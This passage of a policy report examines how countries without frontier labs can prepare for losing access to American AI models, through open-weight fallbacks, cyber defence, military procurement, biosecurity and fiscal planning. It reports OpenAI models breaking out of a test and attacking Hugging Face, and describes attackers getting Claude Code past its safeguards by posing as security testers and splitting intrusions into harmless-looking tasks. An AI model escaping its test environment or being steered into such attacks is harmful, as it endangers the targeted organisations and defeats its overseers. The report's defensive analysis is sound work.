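An exemption for allies would have been useless on 12 June, because Anthropic couldn't tell which users qualified. The exemptions of 26 June avoided this problem by covering particular organisations. A government could therefore ask in advance for a similar exemption for perhaps a few dozen bodies, such as its cybersecurity agency and electricity grid operator. The lab would verify their staff beforehand, and they would keep their access during a general restriction. The United States would give up little by agreeing, and allied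 defenders would be using the model for the purpose the US government wants.

The hosting deals that Leicht favours, or "compute for access", could also include a government-backed agreement that guarantees capacity for the host country's ministries and sets terms for its companies. Leicht's closest example is the technology deal between Britain and the United States, which had stalled by the time of writing. The United Arab Emirates has gone further, but Woodward and Rogoyski report that it had to accept limits on its cooperation with China.

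Guarantees of this kind are worth seeking because they take little effort to obtain, but a country with nothing to withhold in return should assume that its guarantee might fail in a crisis.

### A second supplier

Woodward and Rogoyski recommend at least two independent suppliers, preferably one from each of the countries that produce frontier models, with an open-weight model as a fallback. The last days of June illustrated why suppliers should come from different countries, as most foreign customers could use neither Fable 5 nor GPT-5.6. A contract with a second American company protects a customer if the first company fails or has a dispute with the US government, but not if the government restricts every advanced model at once.

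A Chinese service would still be available then, but using it means sending data to a company under Chinese law. Chatham House warns that a country that mixes American, Chinese and European suppliers may make all of them suspicious, especially in defence. Mistral's models are less capable but politically safer for Europeans. Leicht suggests that European allies could keep a developer like Mistral going as a shared fallback, but strongly opposes making officials use weaker tools in normal times just to support it.

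An agency that builds its software around one lab's tools may need months to rewrite it to switch suppliers. Chatham House therefore recommends that states set aside funds, negotiate replacement deals in advance, and require the systems they buy to work with several suppliers' models.

### Is an open-weight model good enough?

No foreign government can switch off a model that runs on a country's own machines. The most thorough public test of such a fallback is the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, which the British AI Security Institute and its American counterpart published on 23 July 2026. They tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on two hacking tasks. In ExploitBench, the model tries to exploit 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The other is a 32-step attack on a simulated company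 network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours.

| Measure | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 76% |
| ExploitBench tasks in which the model could run any code it liked on the target | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Average step reached on the simulated network | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete attacks on the network | 1 in 10 | 6 or 7 in 10 |

ThreatCluster's *Scmp Kimi K3 Cyber Capabilities Assessed* reports the American averages on ExploitBench, and Woodward and Rogoyski give the rest. The gap is large but probably overstates what a foreign customer would lose. The testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, whereas a paying customer gets a version that refuses many security tasks. The ExploitBench score is also fairly uncertain because it rests on a single set of 41 problems.

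Most of what governments and companies do with AI is also easier than breaking into a browser. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge that two open models, Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3, can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic commercially successful. Woodward and Rogoyski think that much routine security work, such as sorting system logs and reviewing code, doesn't need a frontier model either. Hugging Face used open-weight models to defend itself in July when OpenAI's models broke out of a test and attacked it, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

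Moonshot recently published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the largest open model in the world according to *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (People's Daily Online, 2026). *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days open models take to match scores that closed frontier models reached earlier. On 3 December, the lag was 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 177 days for Amazon's Ergo. A government that distrusts Chinese models can therefore use an American one that is about three months further behind.

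A model three to six months behind the frontier would be good enough for most purposes during an interruption like June's, but less adequate during a long one. If a country lost access to all new models for a year, its stored copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro would end that year about 15 months behind. A country can at least stockpile the open models that exist today, though Leicht's warning that it can't stockpile AI capability is true of services that run on someone else's computers and of future improvements.

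### The hardware to run it

Storing a model is almost free. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 2.8 terabytes at one byte each and fit on an ordinary hard drive. Running the model is expensive, since its developer, Moonshot, recommends linking at least 64 AI processors.

Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a cluster of 100,000 processors costs $3 billion to $5 billion, or $30,000 to $50,000 per processor. At that price, the hardware to run one copy of Kimi K3 would cost roughly $2 million to $3 million, and $100 million would buy enough for about 30 to 50 copies. A small buyer would probably pay more per processor, and these figures exclude electricity and staff. Each copy can serve many people at once, though an AI agent that works for hours uses far more capacity than someone asking a question.

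Whether domestic capacity is worth buying just for emergencies depends on how likely a cut-off is and how long it would last. Suppose, with invented numbers, that losing foreign models costs a country $10 million a day, that domestic capacity would prevent 60% of the loss, and that there is a 10% chance each year of a 19-day cut-off. The expected saving is about $11 million a year. Hardware that costs $100 million and lasts five years costs $20 million a year, so it wouldn't pay for itself. If the cut-off lasted 60 days, the expected saving would be $36 million a year, and the hardware would pay for itself.

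The answer changes if the machines are useful every day. A government could normally use them for confidential work, such as processing medical records or police files, and interrupt less urgent jobs in an emergency. It could also reserve the right to take over machines it already owns. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer has more than 5,000 processors, so on paper it could run dozens of copies of Kimi K3 if ministers were willing to stop the research it was built for.

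Domestic capacity doesn't end dependence on the United States, because the processors are mostly American. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for exports of advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes an exclusion for qualifying buyers headquartered in the United States. An American cloud company may therefore find it easier than the Singaporean government to fill a data centre in Singapore with these chips. Installed chips keep working, which is a good reason to buy them before a dispute starts.

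A government without its own computing hardware could rent access to an open model from a company that hosts it, but the host could run out of capacity when the government most needs it. Krywko (2026), in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after unveiling Kimi K3 because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. If Washington withdrew the leading American models again, customers worldwide would look for replacements at the same time.

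### Could open models be cut off too?

CEPA's *Mythos danger false alarm* argues that open models are appealing partly because no country can suddenly ban their use. This is true of copies a government already holds, but too optimistic about later versions and about the companies that distribute and host the models.

In July 2026, reports that the United States might restrict Chinese open-weight models led 179 technology founders and companies to write to the government in protest. Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others published a similar statement two days later. Woodward and Rogoyski say that OpenAI and Anthropic were arguing for restrictions in Washington that week. An American restriction wouldn't directly bind a Norwegian hospital that uses a Chinese model, but it could stop American cloud companies from hosting the model for the hospital. Washington could also make a similar restriction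 a condition of chip exports.

China might itself stop supplying new models. Its companies publish their weights partly to win users abroad, and nothing obliges them to publish the next model. Beijing could also forbid publication, for example if someone used a Chinese model to attack Chinese targets.

The cheapest protection is to download each leading open model when it is released, check that its licence allows government use, and keep a copy with the software that runs it. A government should do this with models from more than one country. It also needs people to examine the models, since anyone can remove an open model's safeguards and a developer could have hidden unwanted behaviour in it.

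### Practising the switch

A fallback that nobody has used may not work. Models often respond differently to the same instructions, so software that a benefits office has tuned for Claude might give poor answers with Kimi. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend regular tests in which security-critical services switch from the foreign model to a domestic one.

In such a test, the benefits office might cut off its usual model for a day without warning most of its staff. Managers would record which tasks failed, which slowed down, and whether anyone still knew how to do them by hand. Once an office has used AI for several years, the loss of those manual skills may be its main weakness.

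The government also has to decide in advance who gets the domestic capacity. If that capacity covers only a quarter of normal use, ministers need a list that puts, say, hospitals and the payment system ahead of translation and report-writing. The list costs almost nothing to make, and a government with no domestic capacity can still use it to decide which services should go back to paper first.

### Why Europe built Galileo

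European governments have faced a similar choice before. The United States deliberately made the civilian signal of its GPS navigation satellites less accurate until 2000, and afterwards it could still deny the service in a crisis. It never cut off its European allies, but the possibility led the EU to decide in 2002 to develop its own system, Galileo, over strong American objections. Galileo has cost more than €10 billion, and its first services began in December 2016.

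Woodward and Rogoyski use Galileo to warn Washington that even allies will pay to duplicate an American system if they can't trust American assurances. The comparison is less encouraging for the countries that would pay. Europe could spend 14 years on Galileo and still get what it wanted, because a navigation signal accurate to a few metres stays useful for decades. An AI model designed to match the frontier of 2026 would be worth little in 2040, so to keep up, Europe would have to pay for a new frontier model every year, at a rising price.

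Any government can now require software that can switch AI models without being rewritten. Satellite navigation receivers show why this is useful. The EU and the United States agreed in 2004 to make their Galileo and GPS signals compatible, and an ordinary phone now uses both. When Galileo failed for nearly a week in July 2019, most people noticed nothing because their phones kept working with GPS.

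### Was June an aberration?

Access came back within three weeks, and the American government has good commercial reasons not to frighten foreign customers again. An executive order of 2 June also bars mandatory licensing of new models. On this view, Washington has learned from its mistake, and a country that spends $100 million on a fallback probably won't need it.

Later events don't fit that very well. Two weeks after the letter, officials asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, and in September they asked labs to keep new models from Britain's testers. Kahn (2026) had already argued in June, in *Decision on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*, that the United States now had a licensing system for frontier AI but didn't want to admit it. To help settle the dispute, Anthropic also promised the government expanded early access to its most capable models, which makes pre-release review more routine.

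But none of these later measures took a model away from people who were already using it. Delayed access to new models therefore looks more likely than another sudden withdrawal, and it does less damage, because a country waiting for the next model still has the current one. Most governments should plan mainly for delays of weeks or months, but also make cheap preparations for a sudden loss, such as storing model weights and drawing up a list of priorities. Large spending on standby hardware is harder to justify unless the machines would also be used for other work.

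### Don't such controls always leak?

The United States treated strong encryption as a weapon in the 1990s and restricted its export. The knowledge spread anyway through academic papers and free software, and the government had dropped most of the restrictions by 2000. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) predicts that users will likewise get around any single point of control over AI. If that is right, a country that loses access would only need to wait for a way around the controls.

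The comparison with encryption is weaker for closed models, because anyone with a copy of an encryption program could pass it on, whereas the weights of Fable 5 stay on computers that Anthropic controls. A criminal can get around controls with a stolen account or smuggled chips, but a hospital or a tax office has to obey the law and account for what it buys. During a cut-off, attackers might therefore still have access to better models than the public services they attack.

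Open-weight models are how AI spreads quickly and lawfully, and they are currently about three months behind the frontier. They help only countries with the hardware and staff to run them.

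## How can cyber defence and armed forces adapt?

Attackers can use AI against a country whether or not its own defenders have access to the best models. A middle power's efforts to steer AI are unlikely to keep such tools from criminals and foreign intelligence services, so every government has to prepare its networks for attacks that use them. Many armed forces have a further problem, because they rely on foreign companies for the AI they would use in combat.

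### An espionage campaign run mostly by an AI agent

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed that a group it linked to the Chinese state was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to break into organisations. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group got into a handful of them. Its operators told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing the targets' defences. Their software also split each attack into small technical tasks that looked harmless on their own.

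Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. In one typical sequence, Claude spent one to four hours scanning a target, finding a weakness and writing code to exploit it. A person then took two to ten minutes to review the findings and approve the break-in. People also approved the use of stolen passwords and decided what data to take. They had to check Claude's results, which sometimes included passwords that didn't work or public information presented as a discovery. The group mostly used freely available hacking tools, so it mainly gained labour from AI.

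A year later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) found the same method among every class of attacker it had investigated, from state services to lone individuals. One group with apparent links to Russian intelligence targeted more than 20 organisations, including Ukrainian government bodies and makers of drone components. Its AI agents tested its malware against security products and rewrote it until it went undetected. This makes lists of known malware much less useful.

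Anthropic sees only the misuse of its own models and chose its most notable cases, so its report can't show how common such attacks are. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has a wider view, and it has seen a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, according to *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026). *Australia warns of ‘unprecedented’ AI threat* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Australia's cyber agency issued more than 4,400 warnings in a year, 80% more than before. Many of those warnings probably concerned attacks that didn't use AI.

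### From half an attack to a whole one

In March 2026, the NCSC reported that the best public models could complete more than half of a realistic simulated attack on a company network. Eighteen months earlier, they had made almost no progress. Woodward and Rogoyski add that a full attempt cost about £65 and that no public model finished the attack, though that result was out of date within weeks.

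| Reported | Simulated network | Result |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | NCSC's company network | More than half the attack, never all of it |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones, weakly defended | Claude Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 attempts |
| May 2026 | Cooling Tower, also undefended | Claude Mythos Preview finished 3 of 10 attempts |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy, with stronger security | GPT-6.2 Astra finished all 12 attempts |

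The May results come from *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). In February, AISI estimated that the length of hacking task a model could reliably complete had been doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both then exceeded that trend.

The December test is the most worrying. The institute planted weaknesses in its earlier networks, but according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), this one had no planted way in, and the models found their own. GPT-5.6 Sol, released only a few months before them, failed every time. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) puts GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost per success at $168 and its fastest attack at a little over five hours.

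Zero Energy was still easier to attack than a well-run real network. Nobody was monitoring it or responding to attacks, it was smaller than most companies' networks, and a configuration error gave the models more internal access than the institute had intended. The testers had also switched off the safeguards that ordinary customers face. The NCSC nevertheless thinks it possible, and perhaps likely, that the latest models could break into some British companies' networks, especially those that fall short of its basic standards. It expects open-weight models to reach similar ability during 2027, and their users can remove any safeguards.

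### Why poorly funded organisations fall behind

AI makes small targets worth attacking. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rural hospital would pay a ransom of $50,000 and an attack has a 10% chance of success. The expected gain is $5,000, so a criminal who must pay a team $20,000 to attack leaves the hospital alone. If an AI agent can make the attempt for $200, attacking the hospital becomes profitable, as does attacking thousands of others like it.

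Such a hospital is also badly placed to respond. It may depend on scanners whose manufacturer no longer updates their software, and on a single technician who also looks after everything else. An AI tool that finds 200 possible weaknesses doesn't help that technician much if nobody has time to check them. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that whole states can be in the same position. Even before AI agents could run attacks, a ransomware campaign in 2022 led Costa Rica to declare a national emergency.

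Attackers still mostly get in through old weaknesses. The AI-assisted campaigns that Woodward and Rogoyski reviewed relied on unpatched systems, default passwords and services left open to the internet. Faisal reports that the NCSC also found nothing new among the weaknesses attackers have exploited since September. Fixing these problems would therefore stop most of the attacks seen so far.

This evidence is limited, because attackers have little reason to look for new weaknesses while the old ones work. Zero Energy followed many recommended practices, and two models still got in. But the NCSC believes defenders could probably detect such attacks, so monitoring becomes more important as prevention becomes less reliable. Someone also has to be on duty to respond to alerts, which is expensive for a small organisation but fairly cheap for a national agency that monitors hundreds of them.

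The NCSC's advice after the Zero Energy result was mostly familiar:

- Take anything off the internet that doesn't need to be there.
- Patch what remains within hours, not days.
- Replace or disconnect old systems that nobody can patch or monitor.
- Use passkeys, keep backups and practise restoring from them.

New Zealand, a much smaller country, reached a similar conclusion in June, when its NCSC's *Frontier AI* (2026) told defenders that effective security controls remain their best protection. Governments can do all this without a foreign lab's agreement, and the attacks are already happening, so it is some of the safest adaptation spending they can make.

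### A month of testing for £13,000

Governments can also use AI to find their own weaknesses before attackers do. The UK government's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes how teams from nine public bodies spent a month using frontier models to examine government code that was already public. They found 407 weaknesses at a model cost of £13,000, or about £32 each. One weakness would have let a stranger make a government system run commands by hiding them in a comment on a code-sharing site. The teams fixed all the critical weaknesses and found no sign that anyone had exploited them.

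The £13,000 doesn't include staff time, which was probably the larger cost. The most successful teams used the models for narrow tasks, such as tracing one suspected flaw through the code, and had people check everything important. Some of the 407 findings were problems the departments already knew about and had contained.

The pilot's most useful lesson for other countries is that the choice of model mattered less than how the teams used it. A government without access to the best model could therefore get much of the benefit from a weaker one. Weaker models can also be much cheaper, for attackers as well as governments. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that on hacking tasks both models solved every time, the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task, compared with $12.50 for Claude Opus 4.5.

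### Who gets the strongest models first

AI labs have tried to give defenders a head start by sharing their strongest hacking models with selected organisations before releasing them widely. OpenAI gives vetted security workers access through its Trusted Access for Cyber programme. Anthropic's Project Glasswing began in April 2026 with about 50 partners using Claude Mythos Preview. The partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their software within two months, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

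On 2 June, Anthropic extended the scheme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. They included power, water, health and communications providers, and companies whose software other organisations depend on. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* repeats a Financial Times list of 14 of the countries, which are Canada, Japan, South Korea, India, Australia, New Zealand and eight in western Europe. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reports that the access Anthropic offered the EU's cybersecurity agency would also come through Project Glasswing.

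The list, which is incomplete, includes no country in Africa, Latin America or Southeast Asia. Even in the listed countries, only a few organisations got access, though Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers would need such tools. Access was also insecure, since the June directive halted the newer Mythos 5 only ten days after the extension.

A country outside the early-access scheme still benefits when a partner fixes software that everyone uses. But attackers can use a published fix to locate the flaw, and AI helps them exploit it before slow organisations install the update. A hospital that takes three months to patch could be worse off than if nobody had found the flaw. The scheme also doesn't help secure software that only one country uses, such as its tax system. Governments should ask for early access, but they will gain much more from it if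 their public bodies can patch quickly.

### What an army depends on when it buys foreign AI

Targeting software combines drone video, satellite images and intercepted signals, marks objects that look like military vehicles or launchers, and gives officers a list of possible targets. In 2025, NATO bought one such system, the Maven Smart System, from the American company Palantir. A buyer also needs the supplier to provide updates, engineers who can adapt the software to new weapons, and often cloud servers and satellite images.

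Some of this can stop quickly, as Ukraine found in March 2025. After a public quarrel between Presidents Trump and Zelensky, the United States paused intelligence sharing for about a week. The satellite company Maxar also suspended Ukraine's access to images provided through an American government programme. Software on Ukrainian computers could still run, but with less information.

A supplier may also limit how its models are used. In early 2026, the Pentagon and Anthropic clashed over the company's refusal to let its models be used for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Such limits may be sensible, but a small country that disagreed with them would have much less influence over the supplier than the Pentagon did.

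Some buyers decide that they would depend too much on a foreign supplier. In December 2025, the Swiss magazine Republik reported that an internal army assessment had advised against Palantir's software, partly because it couldn't rule out American access to Swiss data. Palantir disputed this. But an army that refuses foreign software and waits for a domestic product may have nothing comparable for years.

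### What a buyer can insist on

A buyer has the most influence before it signs the contract. Its first demand should be to test the system on its own terrain, with a realistic mix of military and civilian objects. Suppose a model correctly classifies 95% of military vehicles and 95% of civilian ones. In a test with equal numbers of each, 95% of the vehicles it marks as military would be military. But in a war zone with 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are military, it would mark 95 military vehicles and 495 civilian ones as military, so about five in six of its suggested targets would be civilian. The buyer also needs to repeat the test after every major update, since an update can change what the model recognises.

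Because of those errors, a person has to make the decision and needs enough time and evidence to judge what the software suggests. In 2024, Israeli intelligence officers told +972 Magazine that they had sometimes spent about 20 seconds reviewing each person marked as a target by an AI system called Lavender. The Israeli army disputed the magazine's account. The REAIM declarations on military AI are voluntary, so an army has to write its own rules on who may approve a strike and what evidence that person must see. It can require the software to show the original images and their age, and to record each decision. There is no time for a long review when a missile or drone is seconds away, so the rules for shooting them down have to differ from the rules for attacking people.

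Controlling data takes more than storing it all at home. A contract can stop the supplier from training on an army's data and require it to return the data in a usable format. Domestic data centres are also targets. In February 2022, a week before Russia's full-scale invasion, Ukraine's parliament allowed the government to move its data to foreign cloud services, and a Russian missile hit a government data centre soon afterwards. Ukraine was right to consider missiles a greater threat than American companies. A country that faces no invasion might choose to store its data at home, or keep encrypted copies both at home and abroad.

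Armed forces need a version of their AI system that works without the supplier's servers. They also need regular exercises in which units lose the system halfway through. Suppliers sometimes grant important customers more independence than they grant others. Israel, for instance, obtained the right to put its own electronic systems into its American F-35 fighters. Most buyers would have to negotiate together to get similar terms.

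### Ukraine's battlefield data

Out of necessity, Ukraine built a large industry of small drone makers that changed their designs as Russian jamming changed. It also built its own system, Delta, to show troops what was happening on the battlefield. The drones recorded millions of videos of combat, which are valuable for training software that lets a drone find and follow a target after losing contact with its pilot.

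On 12 March 2026, Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, offered allies the chance to train AI models on this material. *Ukraine's AI Gambit Shows Middle Powers How to Play a Weak Hand* (Steckler and Winter-Levy, 2026) explains that partners can train on the videos but can't take them away, and that a centre in the defence ministry controls access. A partner that leaves keeps its trained model but loses the new footage needed to keep it current.

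What Ukraine has received is harder to identify. The offer was meant to speed up Ukraine's work on autonomous drones and bring new capabilities to the front. But Steckler and Winter-Levy, writing seven weeks after it began, named no specific weapon, model or security promise that a partner had given in exchange for the data. The returns they do describe came from Ukraine's wider experience with drones. Britain and Germany have long-term partnerships with Ukraine to develop drones and defences against them. A Ukrainian company, SkyFall, won the first round of an American drone competition worth more than $1 billion in contracts. When Iran attacked with drones in 2026, the United States and Gulf countries asked Ukraine for help, and Zelensky asked the Gulf states for money and technology in exchange.

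The footage gives Ukraine limited bargaining power. No other country has similar footage of a large conventional war with so many drones, so the data is hard to replace for now. But Ukraine needs American support far more than the United States needs the videos, so a threat to withhold them would probably hurt Ukraine most. The arrangement works by giving partners a reason to keep working with Ukraine. The data may also lose value as the fighting changes, artificial training data improves and other armies gain experience.

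### Could other states copy this?

No government would want to get its data in the same way, but some collect useful military data in peacetime. Norway, for example, monitors Russian submarines in the far north. Much of this data already goes to allies, so a government would have to bargain over new data or better access.

Steckler and Winter-Levy suggest that Germany and Japan could use their factory data, which might help train robots. This data is continuous and hard to imitate, like Ukraine's, but thousands of private companies own it. A German minister therefore can't offer it to an American lab the way Fedorov offered the drone videos, and a lab could buy what it needs from a few willing firms. Public health records would be easier for a government to control, though patients could reasonably object to their use as a bargaining chip.

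Other armies can more easily copy how Ukraine adapted. They can buy drones in small batches, let soldiers report faults directly to the makers, and keep recordings of exercises in a form that software can learn from. Even a rich force can waste its data. The American navy's ships produce about 150 terabytes of raw sensor data a day, but its surface fleet's chief technology officer said they were capturing only "minuscule percentages" of it.

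## How can economies and public services adapt?

Civilian ministries do most of the work of adaptation. A health ministry has to prepare for people who might use AI to start an outbreak, and a finance ministry has to prepare for workers losing their jobs to foreign software. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) sorts adaptation measures by where they interrupt the chain of events from an AI capability to damage.

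In that chain, someone develops the capability and it spreads to users. One of them uses it in a way that could cause harm, the first harm occurs, and wider damage follows. Labs and their regulators can act on development and spread, but a state without a frontier lab mostly has to act later. It can make the harmful use more difficult or expensive (avoidance), make it less likely to succeed (defence), or limit the damage after it succeeds (remedy). Against a criminal who uses AI to write fraudulent emails, for example, a company can keep its staff's contact details private, train staff to recognise such emails, and put false documents on its servers so that stolen files are less useful.

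A government then has to assess the risks, choose its responses, carry them out, measure whether they worked, and start again. Bernardi and colleagues use "resilience" to mean the capacity to do all of this, not just to withstand shocks. They offer their examples as illustrations and don't compare their merits, so a ministry still has to find out what each measure would cost and how much harm it would prevent.

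### The price of biological defences

AI might help someone with little training to obtain or make a dangerous pathogen. One form of avoidance is to control the materials. Many laboratories order custom DNA from commercial suppliers, which can screen orders by comparing each sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins and checking that the customer is a legitimate researcher. EU law doesn't yet require this screening, though the proposed Biotech Act would.

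RAND Europe's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* (2026) models mandatory screening in 1,000 scenarios that vary more than 200 uncertain inputs. On average, screening would cost €660 million a year over ten years, of which public authorities would pay less than €20 million. Most of the cost would come from suppliers' checks and from research that scientists delay, abandon or move abroad. The net benefit would average €3.5 billion a year. The €4.6 billion in the study's summary is for 2036 alone.

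These benefits depend heavily on how likely a pandemic is. The model starts with a 1% yearly chance of a biological event as harmful as COVID-19, based on a survey of forecasters. If the true chance were a tenth of that, screening would probably cost more than it saved. RAND Europe carried out the study for Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that campaigns for screening, which is another reason for some caution. *Competitive Compliance* (Franz, Hovde and Weathers, 2026) cites a British analysis with a lower return, about £3.50 for every £1 spent, compared with about €6 per €1 in the European study.

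Even a mandatory EU rule would stop only about 35% of attacks in the model, because most of the other attackers would order from suppliers outside the EU. A smaller country acting alone would have the same problem. The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026) reports that Britain has had only voluntary guidance since 2024 and is considering a law, but that it could achieve little unless other centres of DNA production also acted.

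American policy may help. Since 5 November 2026, the United States has had a policy requiring laboratories with federal life-science funding to buy from suppliers that screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides, the letters of genetic code. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, the policy takes full effect in October 2027 and doesn't cover privately funded buyers. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) expects that American conditions for market access could lead suppliers in other countries to screen too, much as European rules sometimes spread beyond Europe.

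Screening also has to keep up with AI. Horvitz (2026), in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, tested four programs updated to recognise AI-redesigned proteins. Two reliably detected even short fragments, and upgrades improved the others. But Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, concede that technical advances could make screening less robust than Sentinel Bio had hoped. They want more than 80% of suppliers to screen by 2030, but say they would give the work lower priority if it stopped being effective.

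A pandemic that starts abroad will reach a country whatever its own DNA suppliers do, so governments also need ways to limit the harm. Early detection gives them more time to act. *Strategies to Improve Detection of Novel Pandemic Pathogens* (Demarsh, Nascimento de Lima and colleagues, 2026) modelled three ways to notice an unknown disease: reports of symptoms, wearable sensors, and samples from the environment. Environmental sampling was fastest, though it lost its advantage with highly transmissible diseases. IFP, an American think tank, proposes a national system that would sequence genetic material from samples, costing up to $100 million a year. That is about 30 cents per American, but a small country would pay more per head because it would need much of the same equipment.

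Sewage monitoring has already had a success. In 2022, British scientists found poliovirus in London's sewage before it had paralysed anyone, and the health service offered a booster to every child aged one to nine in the city. No cases of paralysis were reported afterwards. The UK Health Security Agency is now developing wastewater monitoring to detect a wider range of threats.

Stockpiles have a more mixed record. Finland opened its national reserve of masks in March 2020, when most of Europe was short of them, but some of the masks were very old. Britain had prepared for influenza and held no protective gowns. European countries are now trying to manage their reserves better. JA STOCKPILE's *Stockpile Newsletter No.1* (2026) describes a three-year project with 54 partners in 25 countries, and *Developing material readiness and preparedness in the EU*, from Finland's Ministry of Social Affairs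 and Health, describes two shared EU reserves in Finland. The EU granted €242 million for one of these, a reserve for chemical, biological and nuclear emergencies.

Nobody can stockpile a vaccine for a pathogen that doesn't exist yet, so masks and protective clothing are safer purchases. Like sewage monitoring, they also help in natural outbreaks. A government can therefore justify them without deciding how likely an AI-assisted attack is.

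### Is adoption a race these states can win?

Adaptation includes competing to adopt AI as well as preparing for harm. In a February 2026 paper for the Foundation for American Innovation, Anton Leicht and Dean Ball say they think middle powers could even lead the race to adopt AI, which they expect to take a generation. Adoption requires secure access to foreign models, a public sector that can change how it works, something valuable to sell, and a way to support citizens if income moves abroad.

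A country evidently doesn't need a frontier lab to use AI widely. Microsoft estimated that 64% of working-age people in the United Arab Emirates and 61% in Singapore used AI in the second half of 2025. The United States ranked 24th, with 28%. Among EU companies with at least ten employees, 20% used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% a year earlier, according to Eurostat. Denmark led with 42%, while Romania had 5%.

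It's harder to show that wide use has made these countries richer. The economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations that AI chatbots could affect, and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. Users saved about 3% of their working time on average, but neither their pay nor their hours changed measurably.

Governments have had similar trouble. In a British trial in late 2024, 20,000 civil servants used Microsoft's AI assistant and reported saving 26 minutes a day. The business department separately evaluated its part of the trial and found no evidence that the time saved had made staff more productive. By contrast, the British teams that searched government code for weaknesses gave AI a narrow task and could count what it found.

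The Danish and British studies tested chatbots that could draft a letter but couldn't handle a whole case. Some AI agents now can, so the studies are weak evidence about what agents will do. Their results are still a good reason to measure finished work instead of the number of people with an account.

Models slightly behind the frontier are good enough for most uses, which is why Wired-Gov's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* (2026) argues for adoption in Britain and Canada. Leicht's *Beware the Permanent Periphery* objects that in financial trading, cyber security and some services, AI systems compete directly, so a model is only good enough if it can match a rival's. Both are probably right about different industries. A hospital can schedule operations with last year's model, but a London trading firm may lose money with one that is three months behind.

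Leicht also warns against protecting domestic AI companies. If a government makes firms buy weaker or more expensive local models, the firms may lose customers to foreign competitors and then need protection themselves. South Korea and Taiwan protected young industries that later competed successfully abroad, but Leicht points out that their economies were growing faster than the rest of the world's. Ageing European countries can't expect such growth. The argument is persuasive against making a whole economy buy local AI, but much weaker against keeping a local model as a backup.

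### Lost wages and a bill from abroad

Successful adoption can still leave a government short of money. Suppose, with invented numbers, that companies spend 5 billion a year on foreign AI to replace workers who earned 25 billion. The companies' profits rise by 20 billion. If the government taxes wages at 35% and profits at 20%, it loses 8.75 billion in wage tax and gains 4 billion in profit tax. The overall effect on revenue depends on how many workers find new jobs at the same pay.

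| Share of workers who find equal work | Change in national income | Change in tax revenue |
|---|---|---|
| None | −5 billion | −4.75 billion |
| 20% | 0 | −3 billion |
| 54% | About +8.5 billion | About 0 |
| All | +20 billion | +4 billion |

If between 20% and 54% of the workers find equal work, national income rises but the government loses money. The government would also have to support the others. If none of them found work and unemployment benefits replaced 60% of their wages, the benefits would cost another 15 billion. The benefits don't reduce national income, because they move money between residents, but the government still has to raise that money.

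Leicht emphasises that countries without frontier labs can't tax AI developers as the United States can. But they can tax what the developers sell. The Philippines, for example, has charged 12% value-added tax on foreign digital services since June 2025, though businesses can usually reclaim such taxes. A levy that businesses couldn't reclaim might provoke Washington, which has already threatened tariffs over digital taxes.

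In the example, though, a 10% levy on the AI bill would raise only 0.5 billion. Most of the new income goes to the companies that use AI, as profit. To replace the lost wage tax while everyone was still out of work, the government would have to raise its tax on those extra profits from 20% to about 44%, and some companies would probably move their profits abroad.

If the AI supplier charged 20 billion instead of 5 billion, the companies would gain only 5 billion, and national income would fall by 20 billion if the workers stayed idle. Competition between suppliers, including from open-weight models, therefore protects a country's income as well as its access to AI.

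### Call centres in the Philippines

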